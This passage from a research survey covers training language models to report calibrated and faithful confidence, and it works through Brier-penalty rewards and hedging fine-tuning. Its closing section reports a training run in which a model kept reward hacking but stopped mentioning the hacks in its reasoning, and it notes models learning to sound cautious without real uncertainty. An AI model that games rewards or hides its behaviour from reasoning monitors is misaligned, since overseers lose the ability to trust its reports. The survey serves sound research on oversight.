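Blandfort and Pawar also repeated the self-prediction training of Binder and colleagues on four models. Llama's accuracy at predicting properties of single answers rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, and a smaller Qwen model's rose from 34.2% to 70.2%. Always giving the most common reply would have scored about 43%. The same models barely improved at describing their general tendencies, with Llama's average correlation rising from 0.18 to 0.19 and Qwen's from 0.13 to 0.20.

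They hypothesize that a model computes its answer to a prompt while reading the prompt, so training only has to connect that answer to the report. How often the model gives way to users is a fact about its behaviour across many conversations, and no single run needs to contain it. If none does, the same fine-tuning method can only teach a separate predictor, which associates a kind of question with a number.

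The account explains why the gains were so narrow, but it may be too pessimistic about training models to report tendencies. Plunkett and colleagues had models practise reporting attribute weights, which summarise many choices, and this helped with characters the models hadn't practised on. Blandfort and Pawar suggest training a classifier to predict a model's rates from its activations while it answers questions. If the classifier succeeded, the activations would contain the information and the model would be failing to report it. A simpler test is to have the model write out its answer to each question before it estimates the rate.

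### Rewarding stated confidence

Developers have a practical reason to train models to state the probability that an answer is right. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) credits Lin and colleagues with being the first to use fine-tuning for this, in 2022. They trained a model on examples of stated confidence. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues trained a model on its own answers, marked right or wrong.

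A model can learn to report its confidence accurately without consulting its own uncertainty. If it usually gets three-digit multiplication wrong, it can learn to state low confidence on such problems. Binder and colleagues propose checking whether the skill carries over to very different questions, where associations learned in training shouldn't help, and whether a second model trained on the same record of right and wrong answers does worse. They report that several studies, including one by Lin and colleagues, found some transfer, and that an early comparison between models by Kadavath and colleagues had mixed but generally positive results.

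Since 2025, many researchers have used reinforcement learning. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which makes guessing free and gives a model no reason to state its confidence accurately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add Brier's penalty. If a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the confidence the model states, the reward is

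R = a − (q − a)².

Let p be the real chance that the answer is right. A right answer earns 1 − (q − 1)² and a wrong one costs q², so the expected reward is

p[1 − (q − 1)²] − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)².

The last term is zero when the model states q = p, and p² is largest for the answer most likely to be right. The model therefore does best by giving that answer and stating the true chance that it is correct.

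Not every proper scoring rule works here, because some can favor deliberately wrong answers. If the log score replaces the Brier score, a model that is right half the time and states 50% confidence can expect a reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, using natural logarithms. It would get a higher reward, 0, by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. The log score's penalty has no upper limit, so the penalty for honestly stating uncertainty can exceed the reward for a right answer. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) can use this type of score because the model is rewarded for rating an answer it has already given.

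*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same formula as Damani and colleagues by averaging over users who accept different levels of risk. A user with threshold t gives a reward of 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one, and 0 if the model declines, which it does whenever q is below t. If thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average reward is q − q²/2 for a right answer and −q²/2 for a wrong one. Doubling these gives the reward above.

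### What the calibrated model learned

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on questions about a set of paragraphs, sometimes with the relevant ones removed. The table compares the results. Sensitivity again measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

| Source of the confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
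| Stated, reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Token probabilities of the same model | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Stated, reward with Brier's penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |

Much of the drop in calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 requires little self-knowledge. The model trained with the ordinary reward was wrong 37% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, so it must have reported near-certainty almost every time. A model that reported 62% confidence in every answer would have almost no calibration error. Its average Brier penalty would be 0.62 × 0.38, or about 0.24, compared with 0.37 for the overconfident model and 0.21 for the one trained with the penalty. Most of the improvement could therefore come from lowering every reported confidence by the same amount.

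Sensitivity, the ability to tell better answers from worse ones, is harder to improve in this way, and it rose from 0.50 to 0.69. It carried over almost completely to six other sets of questions, where it was 0.68. The calibration error on those sets was 0.21, far worse than the 0.03 on the original questions but better than the 0.46 of the model with the ordinary reward. The right general level of confidence evidently depends on the kind of question, as it does for people who learn to correct their own overconfidence.

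The token probabilities had slightly higher sensitivity than the trained reports, even though they came from a model that had not been trained to report confidence. The probabilities were poorly calibrated because the model had usually settled on an answer in its written reasoning, so it gave that answer a probability of almost 1 when it wrote it.

Later methods vary the design. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies a form of the Brier score to the probabilities a model assigns to the confidence numbers it might state, so a perfectly trained model would put all its probability on the number closest to the true chance that its answer is correct. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses confidence that the model states in its reasoning. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) extends reinforcement learning from single answers to distributions over answers, which is closer to asking the model to state a full distribution.

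### Why calibration need not bring faithfulness

All these rewards compare the model's number with the truth. Let c be the model's implicit confidence, measured for example by how often it gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. The expected reward was

p² − (q − p)²,

and c doesn't appear in it. Suppose a model answers "Sydney" to 90% of requests for Australia's capital, and that on questions where it is this consistent it is right 60% of the time. A faithful report of 0.9 has an expected reward of 0.36 − 0.09, or 0.27. A report of 0.6 earns 0.36. The reward favours the unfaithful report, and will do so whenever the implicit confidence is itself poorly calibrated.

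A model can still use its implicit confidence, c, to work out p, the probability that its answer is right. If it is right 60% of the time when c is 0.9, it could learn to report 0.6 in those cases. Its reports would then depend on c, and someone who knew the rule could recover c from them. But if it were also right 60% of the time when c is 0.5, the best report would be 0.6 in both cases, and the reports wouldn't show which value c had.

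Training might also close the gap from the other side, by making the model's answers more varied until it said "Sydney" only 60% of the time, though nothing in the formula requires this. Damani and colleagues found that their training made reports more coherent. The model gave more similar confidence when different lines of reasoning led to the same answer, and less often gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. This is a step towards faithfulness, but a coherent model can still report numbers far from c.

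The 0.6 figure is more useful for deciding whether to trust an answer, but it is the wrong number for learning what the model expects.

### Training for faithfulness directly

Eikema and colleagues trained models to report c instead of p. They sampled ten answers from a model to each of 5,654 questions and calculated the share of the other answers that agreed with each one. They then had another model add a matching hedge to the answer, such as "very likely" for a share between 0.8 and 0.9, and fine-tuned the first model on the results. They did not tell the model which answers were right. One trained model wrote, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us", which is an odd way to answer a question but may well reflect the model's uncertainty faithfully.

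The faithfulness score is a version of the usual one that gives equal weight to ten levels of implicit confidence. A model whose hedges are unrelated to its confidence scores about 0.5, and a perfectly faithful one scores 1. Before training, OLMo 2 13B scored 0.52 with an ordinary prompt and 0.58 when the prompt asked it to express uncertainty. After training, it scored 0.78, with 0.76 and 0.77 on two sets of questions from other sources.

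The researchers also checked whether training had changed the model's answers. They sampled 20 answers before training and 20 afterwards, grouped those with the same meaning, and compared the two distributions. The distributions differed little, and accuracy fell by between 0.5 and 3.6 percentage points. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from changes in how the model hedged.

The model may be detecting its own uncertainty and reporting it, or it may have separately learned which kinds of questions it answers inconsistently. For example, it may hedge about obscure films because its answers about them usually vary, without detecting its uncertainty about any particular film. One test that would help decide between these explanations is to train a very similar model on the same hedged answers and see whether it predicts the original model's consistency equally well. Changing the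 original model's answers after training, as Binder and colleagues did, would also help.

### Changing the words more than the state

Training can change a model's self-reports even when it isn't aimed at them. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared models before and after fine-tuning on long written solutions to mathematics and science problems. After fine-tuning, the models' responses contained more hesitation, self-questioning and announced corrections. These expressions weren't associated with lower internal confidence, so the models had learned to sound cautious in a way that didn't reflect their uncertainty.

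A Google training run shows a similar problem when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results on reward hacking from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Reward hacking means earning a reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

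If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone judging the model by its vocabulary would have seen a large improvement while its behaviour got worse.

The run was small and not part of any production model. But in a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This is good evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the model in the first run to stop mentioning them. A model under such pressure can stop using hacks or stop mentioning them, and if it only stops mentioning them, it keeps the reward they earn.
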